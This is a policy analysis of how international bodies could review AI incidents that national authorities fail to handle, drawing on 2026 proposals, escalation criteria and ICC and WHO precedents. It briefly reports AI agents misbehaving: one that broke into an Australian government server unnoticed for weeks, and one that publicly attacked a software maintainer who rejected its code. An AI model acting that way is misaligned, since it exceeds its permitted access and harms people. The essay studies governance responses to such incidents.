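AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. Between then and early December, governments and the UN put forward at least four ideas for international cooperation that touch on incidents.

| Proposal | Who backed it | What it offers on incidents | Review of a government's failure to act |
|---|---|---|---|
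| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, and the president of the European Commission | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Not mentioned |
| Paris Declaration, 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies at the signing | Information-sharing on serious incidents and warning signs; rapid alerts | Not mentioned |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | Greater transparency about serious incidents and near misses | Not mentioned in reports of the summit |
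| Technology stability board | Canada, in talks with other governments | Lessons from incidents, which Canada wants countries to share | Not mentioned in reports of the plan |

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the only one of the four texts that directly raises the idea of a new international institution with its own functions. The one-page statement's signatories include the leaders of Norway, Finland, Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not those of the United States or China.

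They asked UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A capability threshold is a level of ability that makes a model dangerous, such as being able to help somebody build a biological weapon. A model could cross one without anything going wrong, and the Medicare agent might have been below every threshold and still broken into a government server. The proposed institution would therefore convene states because of a model's abilities. A fallback reviewer would instead respond to an incident and how the authorities dealt with it.

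The word "verification" could cover more. An institution that verified that governments enforce the common standards would come close to reviewing national authorities' failures, but one that verified only that companies' models had passed their tests would not. The signatories did not say which they meant, and the ambiguity probably made it easier for all 22 to sign.

The Paris Declaration is more detailed, and companies signed it alongside governments. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the original signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, together with Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. These include both companies involved in the summer's breach, but not Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. Two weeks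 later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, put the total at 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, so others seem to have joined after the signing.

The declaration's signatories recognised the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and of sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents". They included "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover many near misses that the EU's definition does not. The information could pass between companies, between governments, or between the two. Australia could expect to hear about a breach sooner if OpenAI acted on this, although the declaration sets no deadline or penalty.

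The commitment on institutions is weaker. Signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", but did not commit to creating one.

Under the declaration, supervision would stay with the "competent national authorities", which also set or recognise the safety standards that companies must comply with. The declaration sets out no consequence for an authority that does its job badly. Governments also promised secure channels for whistleblowers, which could bring a neglected incident to light, but these channels belong to the governments, so an engineer who thinks that a regulator is burying a report would have no one outside the country to tell.

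The declaration recognises that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including "where harm crosses borders". Such laws could eventually help an affected state as much as an international reviewer would, because they would give victims someone to sue even if the home state took no interest.

The Bridgetown summit took place in Barbados on 23 November. Its formal outcome, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). At the close, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further and asked member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks.

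allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), another UN News report, lists what Guterres had in mind: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put all this into practice. The independent oversight is of models. Guterres wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another, which is how aviation authorities tend to talk about accidents, and is a long way from asking whether a particular government has failed. His term ends on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the plan.

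An interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should have to pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Macron similarly suggested making access to markets depend on accepting the Paris principles. Both ideas rely on a country's power as a customer and would need no international reviewer. But a kill switch only stops a service that the country has bought, so it would not have helped Australia in June, which had not bought the agent that broke in.

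Canada's technology stability board is the least developed of the four. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney spoke to other leaders about a board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that his AI minister, Evan Solomon, had raised the idea of an AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts. Asked whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon pointed to domestic legislation and funding for Bengio's research.

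At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November, Carney proposed shared monitoring methods and shared lessons from AI incidents. He had met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the day before, but Canada's official summary of their meeting includes no mechanism or timetable for working together (EconoTimes, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*). By 3 December, Solomon was telling reporters that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The reports do not specify who would sit on the proposed board, what powers it would have or how it would handle incidents.

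The proposed board's name may suggest that its model is the Financial Stability Board, which Carney used to chair. The G20 countries set up that board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation after the banking crisis. It cannot bind its members, but they agree to undergo peer reviews, in which officials from other countries examine how well a member regulates its banks and markets. A similar technology board could examine how well a member supervises its AI developers, which would be closer to reviewing national failure than anything in the other three proposals. As far as the reports show, Canada has not said that it wants this. Peer reviews are also slow, and their criticism is polite. They usually look at a country's rules and institutions as a whole, so they would not necessarily establish what happened in any one breach.

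### What researchers have proposed

Researchers were designing international AI institutions well before the incidents of 2026, and some of their designs go further than the official ones.

Simon Chesterman, a scholar of international law, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021). He modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert material to weapons. He argues that harmful AI systems will not stay within one jurisdiction and may sometimes be impossible to link to any. He thinks states must remain the main regulators because only they have the authority and means to control private companies. The agency would coordinate states and enforce a few global "red lines".

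Chesterman's agency would be stronger than a fallback reviewer in one way because, like the nuclear inspectors, it would not have to wait for a national process to fail. But it is not well suited to the 2026 incidents. An agency that enforces red lines looks for someone who has crossed one, and nobody seems to have decided to break in during the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches. The agency would need a second function, closer to accident investigation, and a rule for deciding when a state's own investigation was good enough.

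*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, is more of a menu. It describes four possible bodies:

- a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks
- an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, which would set international standards, help countries to apply them and possibly monitor compliance
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would spread access to advanced AI
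- an AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers together to work on technical safety

The UN has since built something much like the commission. Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN panel, was one of the paper's authors.

The governance organisation is the relevant model for fallback review. Ho and colleagues compare it to bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for aviation and audits how well governments supervise their own airlines. An AI organisation with that power could report that a country had no working system for investigating incidents before anything went wrong. A related proposal would certify whole jurisdictions instead of individual companies. But auditing a country's system is different from reviewing a particular case. A country with excellent rules may still conceal one embarrassing incident, and an auditor who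 visits every few years could easily miss it. Ho and colleagues present their models as options, each with open questions, and do not set out a procedure for reopening a particular national investigation.

The closest proposal to such a body is in Ondrej Bajgar and Jan Horenovsky's *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2023). Negative rights are rights not to have certain things done to you, such as being killed, tortured or spied on. The paper proposes using them both as technical constraints on AI systems and as the basis for international regulation, partly because most states have already accepted them in treaties. A matter would move to the international level when a state is suspected of breaching the rules itself or of not protecting people sufficiently.

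"Insufficient protection" is almost the trigger that fallback review needs. It applies to a government that has done nothing wrong itself but has failed to restrain a company. It also depends more on results than on effort, so a government that investigated sincerely but without success could still meet the test. That would help if Australia tried hard but could not get OpenAI's logs. The International Criminal Court's rule, by contrast, depends mainly on whether a state is genuinely willing and able to proceed.

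The human-rights basis makes some incidents harder to review. It is difficult to name a person whose rights the Medicare agent violated, and a near miss, however alarming, may violate nobody's rights. Human rights law also requires governments mainly to protect people on their own territory or under their control. An American failure to supervise OpenAI might count as insufficient protection of Americans but not of Australians, although the Australians are the ones who would need the reviewer. A treaty based on this design would have to extend each home state's duty to people abroad whom its developers' systems might harm.

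Bajgar and Horenovsky were writing about principles for regulation, and they leave the handling of individual incidents largely open. The design would need to specify who may raise the suspicion that sends a case to the international body: an affected government, an injured company, a whistleblower, or the body itself. Suspicion is also a low bar, and a rival government could meet it by citing a newspaper article. The design would also need a time limit, so that national authorities have a chance to protect people sufficiently before a case can be referred.

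## Which incidents would qualify and who could refer them

An international body would have to establish that an incident was serious enough and concerned more than one country before it could ask whether a government had failed to deal with it. Otherwise, complaints about chatbots would overwhelm the body, and governments would have a good reason to keep it out. The definitions in national statutes are a poor guide to which incidents should qualify, because lawmakers wrote them to determine when a company must report to its own regulator.

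The most detailed criteria so far come from *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), by a research team at the non-profit Arcadia Impact. The team started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI law, incident databases and fields such as health and finance, and kept eight as criteria. An assessor works through the eight in order and then chooses to "escalate" (bring in other countries), "alert" (pass on a warning or offer help) or "discard".

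### Eight steps to escalation

1. **Cause.** Was an AI system a causal factor? If the evidence is weak, the assessor keeps the case open and looks for more.
2. **Scope.** Does the incident belong to an excluded field, such as defence?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Did a model give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Did the weights of a dangerous model leak, with no confirmation that anyone has contained them? Does the developer lack a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down? A single yes means escalation, even if nobody has come to harm.
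4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor adds up the harm. "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical component, 60 for similar uses or users, and 90 for similar behaviour in different models.
5. **Severity.** Did the harm reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale, in any of ten categories that range from physical injury to damage to democratic norms? If so, the assessor escalates.
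6. **Spread.** Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalation. So does harm that is still spreading across borders, if it is irreversible or if stopping it requires action in another country. Other harm that is spreading across borders leads to an alert.
7. **Lasting damage.** Did an incident that is now over leave irreversible damage with consequences for other countries? If so, the assessor escalates.
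8. **Near misses.** Would a narrowly avoided incident have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same failure affect other developers or countries? If both are true, the assessor issues an alert.

Under this scheme, either severity or spread is enough to escalate an incident. An incident that reaches level 4 goes to other countries even if all the harm occurred in one, although Gomez and colleagues also argue that a severe incident is a domestic matter if one country can handle it. Step 6 has the opposite problem because, read literally, it would escalate even trivial harm if it occurred in two countries, which any widely used chatbot could cause in ordinary use.

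That may not matter much if escalation means a call between regulators. A body that examines a government's conduct needs a stricter rule, and the obvious one is to require that an incident be both grave and cross-border. The body can also be more selective than the eight steps, which are meant to bring in other countries while they can still contain the incident and so favour acting early on thin evidence. An incident that deserved an urgent alert in June might well need no review in December if the home state had dealt with it properly.

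Whether the Medicare breach would qualify depends on the wording. The harm was slight and confined to one country, and the agent had stopped long before anyone looked, so the breach would not qualify under steps 5 to 7. It might qualify under step 3, but OpenAI's failure to notice the agent is not quite the same as being unable to stop it. It would be more likely to qualify under step 4, if assessors treated it as one of the hundred or so incidents that OpenAI later disclosed.

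### The trial on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the steps to ten documented incidents and to variants in which they changed a detail, such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, at about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
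| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded an influence campaign that used generative AI | Escalate |
| The Pravda network, more than 280 Kremlin-aligned websites, seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
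| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI systems to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert police to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

The steps worked best for incidents with a clear beginning and an identifiable AI system. Step 8, which covers near misses, also worked well. The Moltbook database held about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, but the people who found it reported it, so little harm occurred. Only step 8 accounted for the harm that could have occurred.

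This trial doesn't validate the steps, because the designers judged their own cases with no agreed answers to compare against, and the two Russian cases overlap. Their results also don't always follow their rules. Step 1 should apparently have kept the ricin case open, since the evidence about AI's role was incomplete, yet they discarded it. They also give two explanations for escalating the Grok case. They write in one passage that the combined harm was severe enough, and in another that no category had reached level 4 and the case escalated because it had spread across borders. The second explanation leads them to call the severity test "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. If the designers get different answers from the same steps, a government that wants to avoid a review can easily argue for the answer it prefers.

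The exercise is more convincing as a diagnosis of existing rules, mainly the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause regulators to miss incidents:

- **Waiting for confirmed harm.** A developer can see that somebody has stolen a model's weights but not what the thief does with them. If a law requires an injury first, the report may come too late to prevent one.
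- **Judging each incident alone.** One fake image or one disturbing conversation may fall below the threshold when millions of them together would not.
- **Using legal tests that nobody can apply quickly.** The AI Act covers breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but an engineer has no way to measure such a breach during an emergency. Regulators could agree on measurable stand-ins beforehand.
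- **Looking for events when the harm is a condition.** Emotional dependence on chatbots has no start date. If its existence counts as an incident, the alarm never stops, and if it doesn't count, nobody sees it getting worse. Bank supervisors face the same difficulty with fraud, and react when losses exceed an agreed tolerance.

A fallback body that borrowed its threshold from national law would have all four problems. It would also need to change the time limits in step 4. OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare breach, so a 30-day window counted back from the discovery would have excluded it. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that evidence linking incidents can emerge after a window has expired, but their scheme has no way to reopen one. A reviewer that starts months later could do without the windows.

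### Military cases and near misses

The Israeli targeting case was the gravest of the ten, at an estimated level 5, but the team discarded it because it was military. The team is inconsistent about this exclusion. Step 2 as written excludes no field, but the trial excluded military cases, and Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, a summary of the work, also treat military use as out of scope. The full paper raises the idea of a "refer out" route for grave military cases, or at least a record of them, so that assessors can still spot patterns.

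States would almost certainly demand a military exclusion from a fallback body, as they did for the UN's scientific panel. The home state could then escape review by describing an awkward incident as military after the fact. That description would often be partly true, because the same frontier models serve civilian and defence customers. Under the AI Act, the exclusion depends on the system's purpose, and a dual-use system is covered again when someone uses it for civilian purposes. A fallback body could adopt that rule, but it would have to apply the rule itself, perhaps without seeing classified evidence. Referring military cases elsewhere would not help much. Gomez and colleagues expect national defence and security structures to handle them, which could mean sending a case back to the government whose inaction was in question.

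Under the eight steps, a near miss can produce only an alert unless it meets one of the immediate triggers. A similar limit is probably right for an international reviewer, because governments would resist an inquiry into harm that never happened. But a near miss is also evidence that a national system is not working, and it comes without the harm of a full incident. As a compromise, national authorities could handle a first near miss, and the international body could take up a second with the same cause if the home state had known about the first and done nothing.

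That compromise depends on somebody keeping a record of near misses. In December 2025, 36 experts from 12 countries met in London to discuss serious AI incidents, and a central disagreement was whether the term should cover warning signs or only proven damage. *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary by The Future Society, the think tank that organised the meeting, recommends compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. Companies would probably accept voluntary reporting of near misses more readily than a legal duty, but they would be least likely to report the ones that embarrass them most.

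### How the World Health Organization learns of outbreaks

Governments have used a similar filter for disease since 2007. The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, and their Annex 2 tells officials which events they must report to the World Health Organization (WHO). Four diseases always qualify: smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, and SARS. A single case is enough. For other events of potential international concern, officials answer four questions:

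- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. States must always apply the questions to some diseases, including cholera and Ebola. In 2024, states adopted amendments that added clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause to this group, according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). That wording would have covered the first Covid-19 patients in Wuhan.

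The two-yes rule is easy to apply with incomplete information, and a single yes does not trigger it. An AI version could keep the first two questions, change the third to ask whether the same failure could happen in other countries, and drop the fourth. The immediate triggers in step 3 already correspond to the list of four diseases, which Gomez and colleagues cite as the clearest precedent for them.

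The weak point is that the country with the outbreak does the assessing, and fear of trade restrictions gives it a reason to answer no. A home state assessing an incident at one of its leading AI companies would have a similar reason. Articles 9 and 10 of the Regulations offer WHO a way round this. The text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the procedure:

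1. WHO may take into account reports from sources other than the government concerned. It assesses them, and must try to verify them with that government before it acts.
2. The government has 24 hours to reply or at least acknowledge the request, and to provide whatever public health information it has.
3. WHO offers to help assess the danger and the adequacy of the control measures.
4. If the government declines, and the risk is large enough to justify it, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states, taking the government's views into account.

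Before the 2024 amendments, the last step was that WHO "may" share the information. The new word makes sharing expected but not mandatory. According to WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, the amended text applies from 19 September 2025 to 182 of the 196 parties. The United States, the home state that would matter most for AI, rejected the amendments.

A government also has limited ability to delay a decision. If it and WHO's director-general cannot agree within 48 hours on whether an event is an international emergency, the question goes to an expert committee. The government may put its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting.

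These powers stop short of fallback review, because WHO can tell other countries about an outbreak but does not rule on whether the government concerned mishandled it. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations created a committee on how states implement them, but it is "facilitative and consultative in nature only". The useful part for AI is WHO's procedure for handling reports. A body with the same powers could take a credible report from anyone, put it to the home state and expect an answer the next day. A refusal or failure to reply would then be on record if someone later asked whether the national authorities had failed.

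An international body for AI incidents would receive fewer useful unofficial reports than WHO does, because an AI agent may leave traces that only its developer can interpret. In an outbreak, doctors in several countries can recognise the disease in their patients without help from the government where it began.

### Routes of referral

Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see a danger first but have the least incentive to report it. Developers also don't see everything. Most of the linked Russian incidents left no meaningful signal in any developer's systems, and intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors connected them. A review body that relied on referrals from one type of informant would therefore miss whole classes of incident.

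| Who refers | Failure it guards against | How the route could be abused |
|---|---|---|
| Affected state | The home state ignores harm abroad | To embarrass a rival or get at a competitor's secrets |
| Home state | Its own regulator lacks the skill or the independence to investigate | To avoid acting itself, or to aim the inquiry at somebody else |
| Developer | Nobody outside the company knows what happened | To seek a gentle international finding before a strict national one, or to damage a competitor |
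| Whistleblower | The company and the home state both keep quiet | To settle a score or leak trade secrets |
| Victim | Officials everywhere consider the harm unimportant | To gain leverage in a lawsuit, or to flood the body with claims |
| The body itself | Everybody else is silent, or the incidents look serious only together | To pick on weak states or enlarge its own role |

An affected state has the strongest claim to refer an incident, but a referral amounts to an accusation, and a country that depends on American technology may hesitate to make one. The health rules provide a way to report a risk without accusing anyone. Under Article 9, a state that finds evidence of a risk from outside its territory, such as an infected traveller, should tell WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. With an equivalent rule for AI, Australia could have informed the body on 15 September, when it confirmed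 the vulnerability, without saying whether the United States had done anything wrong.

The International Criminal Court's experience suggests that allowing a home state to refer incidents carries a risk. Uganda referred its conflict with the Lord's Resistance Army to the court in 2003, and the court charged rebel commanders but no government soldiers. A home state might similarly refer a company's conduct in the hope that the body would not examine the state's own regulator. The body could guard against this by treating every referral as covering the whole incident, including the official response.

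Whistleblowers need more protection than WHO's rules would give them. WHO must make the information it receives available to states, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified". Perhaps a dozen people in an AI company know about a particular training run, so the content of a report could identify its author even without a name. An AI body would do better to make confidentiality the default. The Future Society recommends that national laws protect staff who warn of harm before it occurs, and void non-disclosure agreements that stop such warnings reaching the authorities. An international body could not provide either protection by itself.

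Victims would have difficulty using any referral route, because they may not know that an AI system was involved or which company made it. The evidence of psychological harm from chatbots comes mostly from American lawsuits and news reports, although people use the same products worldwide. If the body took complaints from individuals, it would have to group them by cause to manage the volume and to find patterns that no single complaint could reveal.

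Grouping incidents is also the best argument for letting the body start cases itself, because no single company or government sees every incident. The body might choose cases for political reasons, but other institutions have found ways to limit that risk. For example, the International Criminal Court's prosecutor can begin an investigation without a referral from a state or the Security Council, but only with the permission of a panel of judges.

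A sensible design might let anyone send information, as they can to WHO, but allow only states and the body itself to open a case. The body would have to give reasons whenever it refused a state's request to open one. Limiting who can open cases would remove most of the incentive for companies and litigants to misuse the process. The drawback is that a whistleblower with good evidence would need the body to be willing to open a case that could offend a powerful government.

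### Agreements to notify

A more modest idea is to make regulators tell one another about incidents. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* (2026), written after governments had responded separately to the Grok images, proposes that national AI safety institutes, including those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, form a rapid response network with China. Members would be bound to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm crosses a border. Major economies would also sign notification agreements that legally require regulators to respond "within their domestic capabilities" when a counterpart in another country identifies a systemic harm.

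The agreements are attractive because they would need no new treaty body and, according to the article, governments could activate them within months. The article acknowledges that legal powers and political will vary between countries, so it suggests a minimum response that every signatory could manage. Parties to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, including Australia and the United States, already run a round-the-clock network of contact points, but it serves only law enforcement in specific cases, so it would be an awkward fit for an intrusion that no person intended.

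Notification would help a national authority that didn't know about an incident, but national processes can fail in other ways. A regulator could acknowledge the warning and close the file, and the proposal would give nobody the job of deciding whether that response was adequate. A government could also understate its domestic capabilities. The duty to notify would begin only once a regulator had identified the harm, so it would not have helped with the Medicare breach before OpenAI's email in September.

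Such agreements would still make a later review much easier by creating a dated record of who knew what. If Australia had been bound to pass on its findings within 48 hours of confirming the vulnerability, American officials would have had them by 17 September and could not have said in December that nobody had told them.

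## Legal tests for when a national process is inadequate

A dated record could prove that American officials knew about an incident, but not that they handled it badly. An international body would need a legal test to judge how they handled it, and existing law offers three candidates. The most developed is the complementarity rule of the International Criminal Court (ICC). The second is the rule on exhausting local remedies, which has exceptions for national procedures that are not worth trying. The third is the European Court of Human Rights' standard for judging whether an investigation was effective. Nobody wrote these tests for software companies, and each would need changes to work for AI incidents.

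### States that do nothing

Article 17 of the Rome Statute contains the ICC's rules on admissibility, which is the question of whether the court may take up a case at all, as distinct from whether the accused is guilty. The court must turn a case away in four situations:

- A state with jurisdiction is investigating or prosecuting it, unless that state is "unwilling or unable genuinely" to do so.
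- Such a state has investigated and decided not to prosecute, unless the decision resulted from unwillingness or inability.
- A court has already tried the person for the same conduct, and the trial was not a sham.
- The case is not grave enough.

On a quick reading, judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) would have to find a state unwilling or unable to investigate or prosecute before they could hear any case. Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, argued this in 2009. The ICC had charged him over a 2003 attack on the village of Bogoro, and Congo had closed its own proceedings against him and handed him over. Katanga said that Congolese courts were able to try him, and that a state could not give up a case just because it preferred the ICC to handle it. The Congolese government disagreed, telling the judges that it had never investigated Bogoro because it lacked the capacity,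 and asking them to keep the case.

In the ICC's *Judgment on the Appeal of Mr. Germain Katanga* (2009), the appeals judges held that the court must first ask whether any state is investigating, or has investigated and decided not to prosecute. The state's willingness and ability matter only if the answer is yes. If no state has acted, the case is admissible as long as it is grave enough. Under the reading proposed by Katanga, the defendant, a state could have kept the court out forever by being willing and able in theory while doing nothing. The judges added that the ICC cannot order a state to investigate, so there was no reason to expect that Congo would act if the court refused the case.

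This rule is probably the most useful part of the ICC's law for AI incidents. The most likely national failure is that no authority opens an investigation, and under this rule a reviewer would only have to show that none was opened. It would not need to accuse officials in Washington or Beijing of bad faith or incompetence. Such accusations would be hard to prove and would make the officials less likely to cooperate.

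The rule also makes it easy for governments to hand off cases they would rather not handle. *The Katanga Complementarity Decisions*, an article on the case, accepts the judgment as a reading of the statute but criticises it as policy. A state that is already investigating someone can close its file at the ICC prosecutor's request, and the court may then pursue the same crimes or a narrower selection of them. A home state might likewise be glad to drop its own investigation of an embarrassing AI incident. The ICC's judges noted that the court may decline a case that a state has given up, and an AI body would want the same safeguard.

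### What counts as an investigation

The violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 killed more than 1,000 people. The ICC summoned six prominent Kenyans, among them William Ruto, who is now the country's president. Kenya objected that its own police were already investigating all six, and in Ruto's case it submitted 29 documents to support this. The judges found three of them directly relevant:

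- a progress report from March 2011 on the post-election cases, which did not name Ruto or either of the other suspects in his case
- a letter in which the attorney general told the police to investigate the six, dated two weeks after Kenya had filed its objection
- a police report from May 2011, which recorded an open file on Ruto but not what officers had done with it

The ICC (2011) dismissed Kenya's appeal, holding that once the court has named a suspect, a national investigation can block its case only if it covers the same person and substantially the same conduct. The state must also be taking steps such as interviewing witnesses, collecting documents or carrying out forensic tests, not just be prepared to take them.

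The burden of proof is on the state, and its evidence has to be specific. Kenya said, for example, that officers had been revisiting the crime scenes, but it provided no police reports showing when or where. The judges also refused Kenya's request to presume that a government's statements were accurate unless there was compelling evidence otherwise. They first decide whether an investigation exists, and even a half-hearted one counts. Only then do they ask whether it is genuine.

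Kenya's more sympathetic argument was that its police might have had no evidence against people whom the ICC's prosecutor could implicate. The judges replied that a state not investigating a suspect, for whatever reason, has no competing claim to the case. This rule is hard on a government acting in good faith, and it would be harder still in AI, where a developer might give its logs to one authority and not to another.

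Winning the admissibility dispute with Kenya gave the ICC the right to proceed but not the witnesses it needed, and the cases led to no convictions. The prosecutor dropped the charges against Uhuru Kenyatta, another of the six, in 2014, and judges ended Ruto's trial in 2016 because the evidence was too weak.

A body reviewing AI incidents would often have no individual suspect, so it could not copy the same-person test. It would have to ask whether the national authorities were investigating the same incident and the same questions about it. For instance, a government that had examined only how an AI agent got through the government's defences would not have investigated why the developer's controls failed.

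### Opposite results in Libya

In June 2011, the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Saif al-Islam Gaddafi, the son of Libya's dictator, and Abdullah al-Senussi, the regime's intelligence chief. Both warrants concerned the killing and persecution of opponents during that year's uprising. After the regime fell, the new government wanted to try both men in Libya. The court allowed this for al-Senussi but not for Gaddafi.

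The ICC's *Decision on the admissibility of the case against Saif Al-Islam Gaddafi* (2013) found Libya unable to prosecute him, though the judges had no doubt that the government was doing all it could. A militia from the town of Zintan had held Gaddafi since November 2011 and had not handed him over, and Libyan law did not allow a trial in his absence while he was in the country and the authorities knew where he was. The government could not properly protect witnesses, and attempts to find him a lawyer had failed. It also had not produced enough evidence that it was investigating the same conduct as the ICC.

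Under Article 17, a state is unable to proceed only if its judicial system has totally or substantially collapsed or is "unavailable". Libya had working courts, but the judges decided that its system was unavailable because the state could not yet apply it in full in the areas that mattered to this case.

Al-Senussi was already in government custody. The ICC's *Summary of the Decision on the admissibility of the case* describes considerable evidence that Libya had collected against him, including witness statements, written orders, medical records and flight documents. He had no lawyer either, but several lawyers from his tribe had offered to represent him. The judges recognised that security was poor and witness protection absent across the country, but concluded that these problems had not so far harmed this investigation.

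The International Criminal Court's judges also had to decide whether Libya was unwilling to genuinely investigate or prosecute. Article 17 of the Rome Statute lists three signs of unwillingness: proceedings designed to shield the person from criminal responsibility, unjustified delay, and a lack of independence or impartiality. Delay and a lack of independence or impartiality count only if they are also inconsistent with an intent to bring the person to justice.

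Al-Senussi's lawyers argued that Libya was denying him a fair trial. The ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014) rejected this argument. It held that unwillingness generally means sham proceedings that help a suspect evade justice, and that the ICC does not act as a human rights court over national legal systems. The judges made an exception for violations so egregious that the suspect could not receive any genuine form of justice, such as a trial that was merely a prelude to execution.

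An AI body that copied this test could act against a home state that protected its own company, but it could do little about an affected state that treated a foreign developer unfairly, for example by blaming the developer for a breach after a token inquiry. Developers and their home states would probably want a fairness rule added before they accepted such a body.

### What became of the Libyan cases

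Neither decision ended well. Libya never surrendered Gaddafi, and a Tripoli court sentenced him and al-Senussi to death in 2015. JusticeInfo's *Gaddafi's death, the last nail in an ICC coffin* reports that he was murdered on 3 February 2026, with the ICC's warrant still outstanding. On 18 May, the Tripoli Court of Appeal acquitted al-Senussi of all charges over the 2011 crackdown and posthumously cleared Gaddafi in the same ruling, according to Libya Security Monitor's *Qadhafi's intelligence chief al-Senussi acquitted in 2011 crackdown case* (2026), but al-Senussi did not go free.

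Human Rights Watch's *Libya* (2026) describes the acquittal as a reminder that Libyan courts are both unable and unwilling to try serious crimes. The group's international justice director had already complained, in the Coalition for the ICC's *Al-Senussi admissibility ruling sparks mixed reaction from civil society*, that Libya had done little to give al-Senussi basic due process.

An acquittal does not prove that a trial was a sham, and the ICC had to judge Libya's efforts as they stood in 2013. But its judges had returned the case to Libya during a civil conflict, based on an investigation that was still going on. The ICC's prosecutor can ask the judges to review such a decision if new facts undermine it. This is harder after a final national verdict, because the court can then retry the person only if the first trial was a sham or lacked independence. The state's inability to run a proper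 trial is no longer grounds for a retrial.

A body for AI incidents could avoid some of this by deferring to national authorities only provisionally. It could require them to report progress on fixed dates, and resume its own review if they stopped investigating.

Another Libyan case tests how closely a national prosecution has to match the ICC's. The ICC has issued a warrant for Osama Elmasry Njeem over alleged abuses at Mitiga Prison in Tripoli, including the killing of at least 34 detainees. In June 2026, a Tripoli court sentenced him to seven years and four months in prison, reportedly for abuses against ten detainees and one death. Njeem argues that the Libyan proceedings cover substantially the same conduct as the ICC case. The ICC's judges had not ruled on this by mid-July, when Human Rights Watch described the overlap as limited. A home state could try something similar by fining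 an AI developer for reporting an incident late and then treating the whole incident as closed.

### Requests to defer, and gravity

States can object to an ICC investigation before the court has named any suspects. Under Article 18 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must usually tell the states concerned when opening an investigation. A state then has one month to reply that it is investigating the same matters, and can ask the prosecutor to defer to it. The prosecutor must defer unless the judges allow the ICC investigation to continue.

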